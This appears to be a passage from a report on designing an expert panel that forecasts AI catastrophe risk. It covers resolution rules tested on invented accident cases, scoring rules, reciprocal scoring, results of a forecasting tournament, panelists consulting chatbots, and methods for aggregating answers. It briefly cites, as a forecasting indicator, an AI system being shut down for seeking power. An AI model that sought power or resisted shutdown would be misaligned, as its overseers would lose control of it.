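| Source | The final report of an official investigation, including its central estimate of excess deaths; for damage, the government's estimate, including lost output |
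| Data vintage | The last figure available two years after the event began |
| Deadline | The event begins between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2036; the judges decide by the end of 2039 |
| Judge | A majority of five people from outside the panel and the AI industry, who don't see the forecasts: an accident investigator, an epidemiologist, an economist, a security specialist and a computer scientist |
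| Fallback | Court records, death registrations and insurers' estimates |
| Annulment | Only if secrecy or lost records prevent at least three judges from voting |

For this rule, an AI system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data. Three imaginary cases test the wording.

Suppose that in January 2031, an AI system that balances a power grid misreads a sensor and cuts off a region during a cold spell. Investigators first estimate 45 excess deaths, then raise the estimate to 80 a year later. The higher estimate counts because it comes within two years, so the blackout passes the threshold. The judges then consider what would have happened without the AI system. If the investigators found that human operators would probably have kept the power on, the judges resolve the question as yes. A rule that counted only deaths directly traced to the blackout might have missed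 most of the victims, since death certificates seldom list a power cut as the cause.

The second case is an attack. In 2033, criminals use an AI agent to find a flaw in payment software and shut down several banks for a week. Insurers estimate the damage at $75 billion, but the government estimates $130 billion because it includes lost output. The government's figure takes precedence. If inflation has averaged 2.3% a year, the damage in 2026 dollars is

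$130 billion / 1.023⁷ = $111 billion

The attack is therefore large enough. An estimate of $115 billion would have fallen just short, at $98 billion. The judges also have to decide whether the criminals needed AI. The attack counts if their own hackers would probably have taken three years to find the flaw without AI, but not if they would have taken three months. Without the rule's one-year limit, the judges could keep arguing about whether skilled people would eventually have succeeded.

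The last case develops slowly. Between 2028 and 2032, software that recommends drug doses in several hundred hospitals occasionally recommends far too much. These errors kill 64 patients over four years, but never more than 22 in any 12 months, so the answer is no. This rule is reasonable if the question is meant to help a ministry prepare for sudden emergencies, though many people would call this an AI disaster and a newspaper might accuse the panel of ignoring it. A separate question could cover all deaths from AI errors in a given year. Alternatively, the founders could include slow disasters in this question by lengthening the 12-month window before the first wave. Lengthening it in 2032 would change what the early forecasts were about.

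The founders should give a dozen cases like these to several people who did not help write the rule, and ask each to decide alone. If their answers differ on more than one or two cases, the founders should redraft the rule.

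## Scoring forecasts, including those that cannot be settled for decades

Once the staff have recorded an outcome, they can score the forecasts. Scores show how reliable the panel has been and give its members a reason to think before answering. But a badly designed score can reward members for giving answers they don't believe.

### Why honesty pays

The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.36.

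The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best on it by reporting what they believe. Take an invented panelist who believes an event has a 30% chance:

| Answer | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In general, someone who believes *q* and answers *p* expects to score

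*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the answer, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The score has to use the squared gap between forecast and outcome. With the plain gap, the same panelist would expect a score of 0.42 from an honest answer and 0.30 from answering zero. Anyone who thought an event had less than a 50% chance would get the best expected score by calling it impossible, which would make the panel useless for forecasting rare disasters.

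The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. A panelist who believes 2% but carelessly answers 0.2% raises their expected penalty by only about 0.0003, roughly a thirtieth of the increase from answering 40% when believing 50%. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Under this score, the careless 0.2% adds about 1.4 times as much expected penalty as the careless 40%. An answer of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so the staff need to set a minimum answer. A risk panel could reasonably publish Brier scores, which readers find easier to follow, and use logarithmic scores for questions where most answers are below 5%.

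Scoring a quantile forecast means penalizing low and high answers at different rates, except for the median, where the rates are equal. Suppose a panelist's 75% quantile for the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030 is 28%. If the true figure is 38%, the answer is ten points too low and the penalty is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. If the true figure is 18%, the answer is ten points too high and the penalty is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Raising the answer by a point reduces the penalty by 0.75 when the outcome is above the answer and adds 0.25 when it is below. These effects balance when the outcome is three times as likely to fall below the answer as above it, which is the definition of a 75% quantile.

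### Turning scores into prizes

A proper score encourages honesty only if the reward rises in proportion to the score, and in a contest it doesn't. Suppose 100 panelists all believe an event has a 2% chance, and the best score wins $1,000. If the others answer 2%, a panelist who answers 1% has a 98% chance of winning. Adding questions weakens the incentive to give extreme forecasts but doesn't remove it, because the winner of a large contest is often someone who took extreme positions and was lucky.

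A safer method is a lottery for a fixed prize on each question that resolves, in which each panelist's chance of winning is 1 minus their Brier score on that question. The panelist who believes the probability is 30% then has a 79% chance of the prize after an honest answer and 75% after answering 10% or 50%. Panelists' attitudes to risk don't change which answer is best for them, because the answer affects only the chance of winning.

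Even fair prizes will mostly reward luck for a long time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. A panel that asked six short-term topical questions a year would need about 17 years to ask that many, and many of its founding members would have left by then. The prizes can still encourage effort, but the staff shouldn't rank individuals on a few results.

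### Herding, publicity, employers and causes

Some motives for misreporting are stronger than any prize the panel could afford. A member who believes 10%, but has read that the last published median was 4%, might answer 5% to avoid looking foolish. The Brier score does little to discourage this herding, because it worsens the member's expected score by only 0.05², or 0.0025. A member who wants attention has a motive to move away from the median, because forecasts close to everyone else's rarely make the news. An employee of an AI company might say 0.5% out of loyalty while believing 5%.

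Members can also use their answers to argue for a policy. If 15 members of a 300-person panel answered 50% because they wanted stricter regulation, and everyone else said 2%, the mean would rise from 2% to 4.4%. Scoring can't discourage this on questions about human extinction, because no panelist would survive to be rewarded for predicting it.

The economic surveys keep forecasters anonymous, which weakens both pressure from employers and the temptation to seek publicity. Anonymity is less useful against advocacy, and may even make it easier, because forecasters don't have to defend their forecasts in public. The US survey's identification numbers are a good compromise, because they let researchers score the same person over many years, as Clements did, without revealing who it is.

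An AI panel could copy this system, but identification numbers alone would protect its members less well. If the public data listed each person's profession, region and type of employer, one row might describe the only economist in Asia who works at a leading AI lab. Written explanations could also identify members, who may repeat phrases from their own articles. The staff should remove details that single people out and publish the explanations without the identification numbers.

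### Predicting another group's forecast

Most of a risk panel's core questions will resolve too late to reward anyone for accuracy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, which the organisers can observe immediately. The organisers divide people with good forecasting records into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

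The hope is that the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to study the question carefully. The paper describes three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. Any of these numbers could become the agreed answer, even zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same number, their best choice is to do the modelling too.

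That second condition is doubtful for AI risk. In the paper's formal model, forecasters care both about the truth, with weight *α*, and about the prize, with weight *π*. Their best answer is a weighted average:

answer = (*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected answer of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

If forecasters expect the other group to agree with them, the prize gives them no reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose instead that a panelist believes the chance of a catastrophe is 10% but expects the other group to say 4%. If reporting her own belief and winning the prize carry equal weight, her best answer is 7%. If the staff triple the weight on the prize, it falls to 5.5%. Karger and colleagues favour large prizes because these encourage effort, but when forecasters know that they disagree, large prizes also encourage conformity.

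The method did well in a randomised experiment in June 2021. The researchers asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. In one group, $100 prizes went to the five people closest to the actual outcomes. In another, they went to the five closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that the prizes would go to people chosen at random. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so that more negative numbers are better:

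| Group | Median forecasts only | All five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Forecasters offered either kind of prize did clearly better than those offered none. On median forecasts, the two prize groups did almost equally well. Across all five quantiles, people paid for matching outcomes did slightly better than the other prize group, which matters for a panel that cares about the tails.

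But the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing for prizes based on real outcomes less than four weeks away, so they had good reason to be accurate. On a question about 2100, neither they nor the people trying to match them would have that reason, and both groups could settle on a respectable number that nobody had examined.

A second study, in the summer of 2020, shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards,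 seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only 15%.

Confidential information is a further problem. If a forecaster knows something the other group doesn't, the prize rewards them for ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But an employee who has seen an unreleased model fail a safety test can't expect outsiders to discover the failure, so the prize would discourage the panel's best-informed members from using what they know.

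A panel that exists to measure belief should therefore ask two questions. Members would first give their own probability, which goes into the main series. They would then predict the median answer of another group, and the staff would pay only for the accuracy of that prediction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) also treats this kind of scoring as a supplement to ordinary scoring, and proposes extending it to judgements about which questions are most informative and which explanations are most insightful. The second question would be useful even without prizes because it could reveal worries that experts keep to themselves, for example if most members gave a probability of 10% but expected everyone else to say 4%.

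### Looking for early signs

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that should change what people believe about the distant future. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simple diagrams of such events, with probabilities on the branches. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its "ultimate question" was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. One of the indicators the experts found most informative is whether an AI system will be shut down for seeking power, which Manifold reproduces in *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*.

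A good indicator has to be uncertain as well as important. Suppose a panelist puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and considers two possible events:

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 1% | 1.5% |
| Average change in the panelist's estimate | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |

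The last row weights each possible change by its probability. For event A, that is 25% × 3 + 75% × 1 = 1.5. Event B sounds far more alarming, but it almost certainly won't happen, and the panelist will learn very little from its absence. The software can also check these numbers for consistency, since 25% × 5% + 75% × 1% has to equal the panelist's overall 2%.

When event A resolves, the staff can score the panelist's 25% in the ordinary way. If the event happened, they can also check whether the panelist's next estimate of catastrophe rises to about 5%. An estimate that stays at 2% needs an explanation. Other news may have been reassuring, or the panelist may not have thought carefully about the 5%. Neither check shows whether 5% was right, because someone can predict every indicator correctly, revise consistently and still be mistaken about how the indicators relate to catastrophe.

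People who disagree about AI risk also tend to look for different signs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The forecasters searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them, though theoretical arguments hadn't. A panel should choose indicators from both lists, because one side's list could fail to change the other side's opinions whatever happened.

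### Three years after the tournament

If people who forecast the near future well also agreed about distant risks, a panel could use its short-term scores to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, allows a first test. The Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines from a few years away to the end of the century. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

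Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
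| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the Olympiad question is scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84.

Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, so the forecasters weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. A panel should calculate both formulas for every question it scores, because a good average score may only mean that little changed.

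The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate group didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate.

A modest relationship between short-term accuracy and estimates of AI risk could have gone undetected. Thirty-eight questions on several subjects is a small sample, and one surprise, the speed of progress in language models, affected several of them at once. The superforecasters' greater surprise at AI's progress is not yet a reason to discount their low estimates of AI risk, since a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is. A panel therefore can't yet use short-term scores to identify the members with the best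 estimates of catastrophe.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Relying on one person's statement may work for an eight-year question, but a panel meant to last for decades shouldn't need a particular person to be available to settle its questions.

### When panelists consult AI

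Panelists can now ask an AI system for a forecast, and the answer is likely to be good on short-term questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model trailed superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026 that gap had probably closed, and the institute ranked a system from the company Cassi AI above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

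Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated. It also points out that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so the model may have done little more than copy them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that no entrant on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the market price.

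A newer tournament avoids the problem of an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the platform Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but as teams the two sides are now about level. The questions in these tournaments resolve within months. A typical example, according to Metaculus, is how many cars Tesla would deliver in one quarter.

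AI systems have been less successful at forecasting AI itself. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. There is no record by which to judge AI forecasts of catastrophes. That same September, the Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts from a group of leading models. A human panel can usefully compare its forecasts with these, as long as the panelists aren't copying their answers from the same models.

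Some economists have simulated the panelists. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) collected the characteristics of real members of the US survey and had a language model answer as each of them, using the economic data available at the time. The simulated forecasts resembled the human ones and were often more accurate, especially at longer horizons. According to a summary by one of the economists (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024, *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*), the simulation covered 23 variables from 1999 to 2023 and reproduced both the typical forecast and the amount of disagreement.

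The human panel is still needed. The model received the panel's previous median forecasts, and the economists attribute much of its advantage to information in past human forecasts. If the humans stopped answering, that information would soon be out of date. Models may also have learned from their training data what happened in the years they are supposed to be forecasting.

Changes in the language models are a bigger problem for a long series. *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England paper, found that models released later perceived higher inflation, and concluded that this drift made the models unfit for simulating survey answers. A simulated AI risk panel could report rising worry because the staff had switched to a newer model. The staff should never use simulated answers to replace those of members who leave or skip a wave.

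The same drift can enter a human panel when its members consult chatbots. Suppose every panelist's own estimate of the chance of some disaster is 2%, a popular chatbot's estimate is 4%, and everyone reports the average, 3%. If a new version of the chatbot then estimates 8%, everyone reports 5%. The matched series shows a clear rise, although nobody's own view has changed. Averaging with the same chatbot also reduces reported disagreement. Two members whose own estimates are 0% and 10% would report 2% and 7% after consulting the first version, which halves the gap between them.

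Shared tools also make a large panel less informative than it looks. If every pair of members' errors has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* members carry as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 300 members and a correlation of 0.05, the panel provides as much information as about 19 independent forecasters. If reliance on the same few AI systems raised the correlation to 0.2, that number would fall to about five. AI advice could make each member more accurate but leave the panel with less independent evidence about whether the advice was right.

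A ban on consulting AI systems would be impossible to enforce, and it would make the panel less realistic, because the experts who advise governments will use them too. The staff can instead ask members to answer each core question before consulting any AI system, and let them revise their answers afterwards. The first answers would form the main series. Members should also report which system they used and whether it gave them a number.

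On the day each wave opens, the staff should ask the most widely used AI systems the core questions and store the answers with the exact version of each model. If the panel's average later jumps towards a new model's forecast, researchers will be able to check whether the members who consulted that model moved more than those who didn't. This wouldn't prove that the forecast caused the shift, because members choose for themselves whether to use AI. Once a year, the staff could therefore show a random half of the panel an AI forecast before they answer a topical question. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure how strongly such forecasts influence experts, without affecting the core series.

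## Combining and publishing the answers

When a wave closes, the staff have several hundred answers to each question, but most readers want one number. Reasonable ways of combining the same answers can produce figures that differ by more than a factor of ten, so the staff should choose a method before the first wave and keep it.

### Four ways to combine the same answers

Suppose five panelists put the chance of some AI disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%.

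The median is 1%. It suits a reader who wants to know what a typical expert thinks, since as many panelists gave higher answers as lower ones.

The mean, 11.3%, suits someone who trusts all five panelists equally. If that person picked a panelist at random and adopted their view, the chance of a disaster would average 11.3%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The staff turn each probability into odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability:

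(0.0010 × 0.0050 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.0193

0.0193 / 1.0193 = 1.9%

Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds is the same as averaging their log-odds, the scale that staff can use to link two wordings of a question. This method treats differences between experts as ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as the step from 1% to 9%. It suits readers who want to know what probability the experts would reach if they met halfway on how strong the evidence is.

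The staff combine the experts' full forecasts into a pooled distribution by averaging the probability that each expert gives to each outcome, with equal weights. For a yes-or-no event, the result is the mean of the experts' probabilities. For a quantity such as deaths or investment, the pooled distribution gives the probability of each outcome for someone who trusts every expert equally.

The first three methods react very differently when answers change:

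| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1% | 11.3% | 1.9% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 1% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 1% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone's odds double | 2.0% | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The mean mostly reflects the one alarmed panelist. The geometric mean falls by more than half if the least worried panelist types two extra zeros after the decimal point, and it falls to zero if anyone answers 0%. The last row shows the effect of news that all five find equally worrying. The odds implied by the median and the geometric mean double, as they should, but the odds implied by the mean rise by only about half.

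For a panel that measures belief, the median is the best headline figure, but the mean should always appear beside it. If the median were 1% but one expert in five put the probability of a disaster at 50%, a ministry that saw only the median wouldn't know about that minority. LEAP's published forecasts of an AI catastrophe are medians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the probability at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The means could be several times higher if a few experts are very worried.

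Medians are unsuitable when panelists divide 100% among several options, because the medians may not add up to 100%. If three experts split their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 20/30/50 and 10/80/10, the medians are 20%, 30% and 10%, which add up to only 60%. Murphy and colleagues therefore report means for LEAP's questions of this kind. The choice made little difference to the rapid scenario, for which the mean answer was 23% and the median 20%.

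### Splitting the spread in two

A pooled distribution can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance of the experts' means

Two experts might forecast the number of AI accidents next year, one with a mean of 10 and the other with a mean of 30, both with a standard deviation of 8.

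uncertainty: (8² + 8²) / 2 = 64

disagreement: [(10 − 20)² + (30 − 20)²] / 2 = 100

disagreement's share: 100 / (64 + 100) = 61%

The two parts add up to the total only as variances. Their standard deviations are 8 and 10, which sum to 18, but the total standard deviation is 12.8.

The split helps the staff decide what to do next. If most of the variance comes from disagreement, they could look for the evidence or definitions that divide the experts. If most of it comes from uncertainty, the experts would have little idea what will happen even if they all agreed.

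Across all the questions in LEAP's first three waves that allow the calculation, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. The split varies by question. For the share of work hours that AI will assist, uncertainty's share falls from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, it rises from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040. So disagreement doesn't always account for a larger share of the variance in forecasts for later years.

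These percentages are rougher than they look. Variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, and LEAP's organisers ask for no quantiles below 25% or above 75%, so the curves they fit determine much of each expert's variance. Readers can check the result against simpler ranges, which Murphy and colleagues also publish. For work hours in 2030, they are:

| Range | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' median forecasts | 9% | 30% |
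| Median of the experts' 25% quantiles, and of their 75% quantiles | 9% | 28% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% | 34.6% |

The first range shows disagreement between experts, the second gives an idea of how uncertain individual experts are, and the third combines the two. The second isn't necessarily any one expert's forecast, because different experts may give the median answers for the 25% and 75% quantiles.

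Allayioti and colleagues at the ECB use the same identity, defining aggregate uncertainty as average individual uncertainty plus disagreement. They report that aggregate uncertainty rose after the global financial crisis and again after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Disagreement itself can have more than one cause. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy. Respondents gave an overall forecast, a forecast for each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, and a probability for each scenario. Two invented pairs of economists show why the extra questions are useful:

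| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 50% | 6% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Kira | 20% | 6% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Leo | 30% | 7% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Mina | 30% | 3% | 2% | 2.3% |

Jonas and Kira are 1.2 points apart, and they disagree only about how fast AI will improve. Leo and Mina are also 1.2 points apart, but they disagree only about what very capable AI would do to the economy. A new benchmark result could bring Jonas and Kira closer together, but it wouldn't narrow the gap between Leo and Mina.

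Karger and colleagues found that real experts are more like Leo and Mina. Most of their disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, although one prominent view had been that it came mainly from different beliefs about the pace of progress. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts assuming rapid progress were further apart. A panel that published only the overall forecasts would have overstated the consensus.

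### When pooling good forecasts makes a bad one

Murphy and colleagues warn that a pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. They cite Ranjan and Gneiting, who showed that pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one.

A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose a type of AI system is dangerous half of the time, and two experts each run a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a bad result, an expert says there is an 80% chance that the system is dangerous. Each expert is perfectly calibrated. If both tests give bad results, the pooled probability is also 80%, but the two results together justify much more confidence:

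(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

Over many such systems, the pooled forecast would be 80% when the danger was real 94% of the time. The median and the geometric mean of odds would also be too low, because no kind of average can be higher than the highest answer.

The staff could correct for this by moving the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, but that would be right only if the experts' evidence were independent. If both had read the report of a single test, 80% would be correct. Nobody knows how much evidence AI experts share, and the ECB panel's combined distributions have already been too narrow. A panel should publish its pooled distribution as a description of what experts believe and leave such corrections to outside researchers.

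### Should accurate experts count for more?

The best-known method of weighting experts by performance comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. The staff ask each expert for probability distributions on test questions whose answers the staff know or soon will. They then give each expert a calibration score and an information score. The calibration score depends on whether the true answers fall in each part of the expert's distributions as often as the expert's probabilities imply. The information score is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts with very low calibration scores get no weight.

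Suppose two experts each give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for 20 quantities. Five of the true answers should fall in each quarter of each expert's distributions.

| Expert | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Omar | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance alone. Omar's ranges are much too narrow, since 18 of the 20 answers fall outside his middle half. If the two had equal information scores, Nora's answers would get about 500 times as much weight as Omar's.

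There is a good case for such weights when the test questions resemble the real ones. Murphy and colleagues cite research by Mellers and others that found superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. A panel that forecasts cybercrime losses every year could reasonably give more weight to members who have forecast them accurately before.

The evidence for equal weights comes partly from economics, where Capistrán and Timmermann found that the simple average beat most alternatives. LEAP's data also suggest that weighting by accuracy wouldn't move forecasts of AI progress consistently in one direction. Murphy and colleagues split 832 members of the public into a more accurate and a less accurate group, based on their earlier answers to 24 questions about events less than six months away. They then compared the two groups on 68 forecasts about AI. There was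 no statistically significant difference in half of the cases. The more accurate group expected less progress in 28% and more in 22%.

For catastrophes, no test question is close enough to the real question, and the Institute found no link between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk in its 2022 tournament. Cooke's method would also make a long series fragile, because if Nora held most of the weight and then retired, the panel's figure could jump even though nobody had changed their mind. The headline series should therefore weight members without regard to accuracy. For questions that resolve often, the staff could publish a performance-weighted version beside it, with weights fixed before each wave opens.

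### What an average hides

A single figure can leave out a lot about a panel's forecasts. In the early years of the ECB's survey, a histogram of the panel's long-term inflation forecasts had three peaks. Allayioti and colleagues report that the most common answer has settled at 2.0% since July 2021, when the ECB reviewed its strategy and adopted a clear 2% target.

The shape of the histogram matters because different sets of answers can have the same mean and median. If 20 forecasters say 1.5%, 20 say 1.8% and 20 say 2.1%, the mean and median are both 1.8%, just as they would be if all 60 said 1.8%. But when the answers are split, the forecasters may have understood the bank's target in three different ways, and the bank might need to explain it better. Allayioti and colleagues write that the histogram gave them considerable insight into how forecasters understood the target and how far they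 trusted it.

The average answer on an AI risk panel could be a figure that no member believes. If half the members say 0.1% and the other half say 10%, both the mean and the median are about 5%. The staff should publish a histogram for every core question, using the same bins in every wave. For small probabilities, the bins could divide at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, since bins ten percentage points wide would put nearly everyone in the first one.

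### What to publish, and when

The staff should release each member's original probabilities and quantiles in anonymous form, along with the weights and code used for every published figure. Readers could then calculate any average they prefer, and a researcher in 2050 who distrusts the fitted curves could start again from the quantiles.

LEAP's organisers set a good example by publishing their questions in full. In their paper, Murphy and colleagues print the questions with their background information and resolution criteria, list the links that panelists could follow, and include screenshots of the survey. They also mark an explanatory note that participants did not see.

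**A log of corrections.** The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected its mistakes openly, as it did with the scenario question. But corrections scattered through footnotes and comments are easy to miss, and they can be wrong themselves. In the first version of the LEAP paper, the footnote that corrects the total for blue-collar workers is also attached to the total for white-collar workers. The white-collar total needed no correction, as adding up the six occupations shows.

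A log should list each correction's number, date, old text, new text and reason, along with every published figure it affects. Someone other than the person who found the mistake should check the entry. Each report should carry a version number, and old versions should stay online, marked as out of date.

An AI panel should announce its release dates a year ahead, so that nobody can delay awkward results or time them to influence a vote in parliament. The ECB's staff, for example, publish each survey report on the working day after the Governing Council meets to discuss it. A fixed date matters most when the results are likely to attract attention, which can change over time. Visits to the ECB survey's website have risen and fallen with inflation. If a ministry sees the panel's results early, the staff should disclose how early. AI companies should get them at the same time as everyone else.

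### A dispute over one paragraph

Most people who hear about a wave will read only the summary. LEAP's fifth wave shows how even an accurate summary can cause problems. Respondents predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on the ForecastBench benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute published a full report on February 23, 2026, along with a short blog post. In the post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

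Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the word "bullish". The post left out the Institute's explanation, given in the full report's summary, that many forecasters thought AI did well on data-rich questions, such as weather and sport, but struggled with geopolitical judgement. Others thought the benchmark favoured AI, because it compared new systems with human forecasts from 2024 and gave AI many attempts. One respondent argued that with enough evaluations, some system would eventually pass by luck. This is a real concern, because if 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 64%.

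The Institute's version has some merit. The dates were correct, superforecasters gave the earliest one, and the post acknowledged that people debated the significance of the achievement. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Not every superforecaster Good Judgment quotes thought the benchmark was easy for AI. One called beating the superforecasters' median a much higher bar than being competitive, and expected the last improvements to be "brutally hard".

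Still, the omission changed what a casual reader would conclude. Someone who learns that superforecasters are bullish will probably assume they expect AI to replace them by 2028. One more sentence could have explained that many of those who gave an early date were predicting a score on a test they didn't think measured their work.

The argument resumed in July, when the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the benchmark. This time, its blog post had a separate section of caveats, including the age of the human forecasts, and promised a new round with superforecasters in the autumn. Good Judgment complained that the caveats came too late in the Institute's thread on the social network X for most readers to see.

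The thread described several models as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. If humans and AI were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a human lead at least as large as the one observed about 15% of the time. This result proves neither that humans are better nor that the two are equal.

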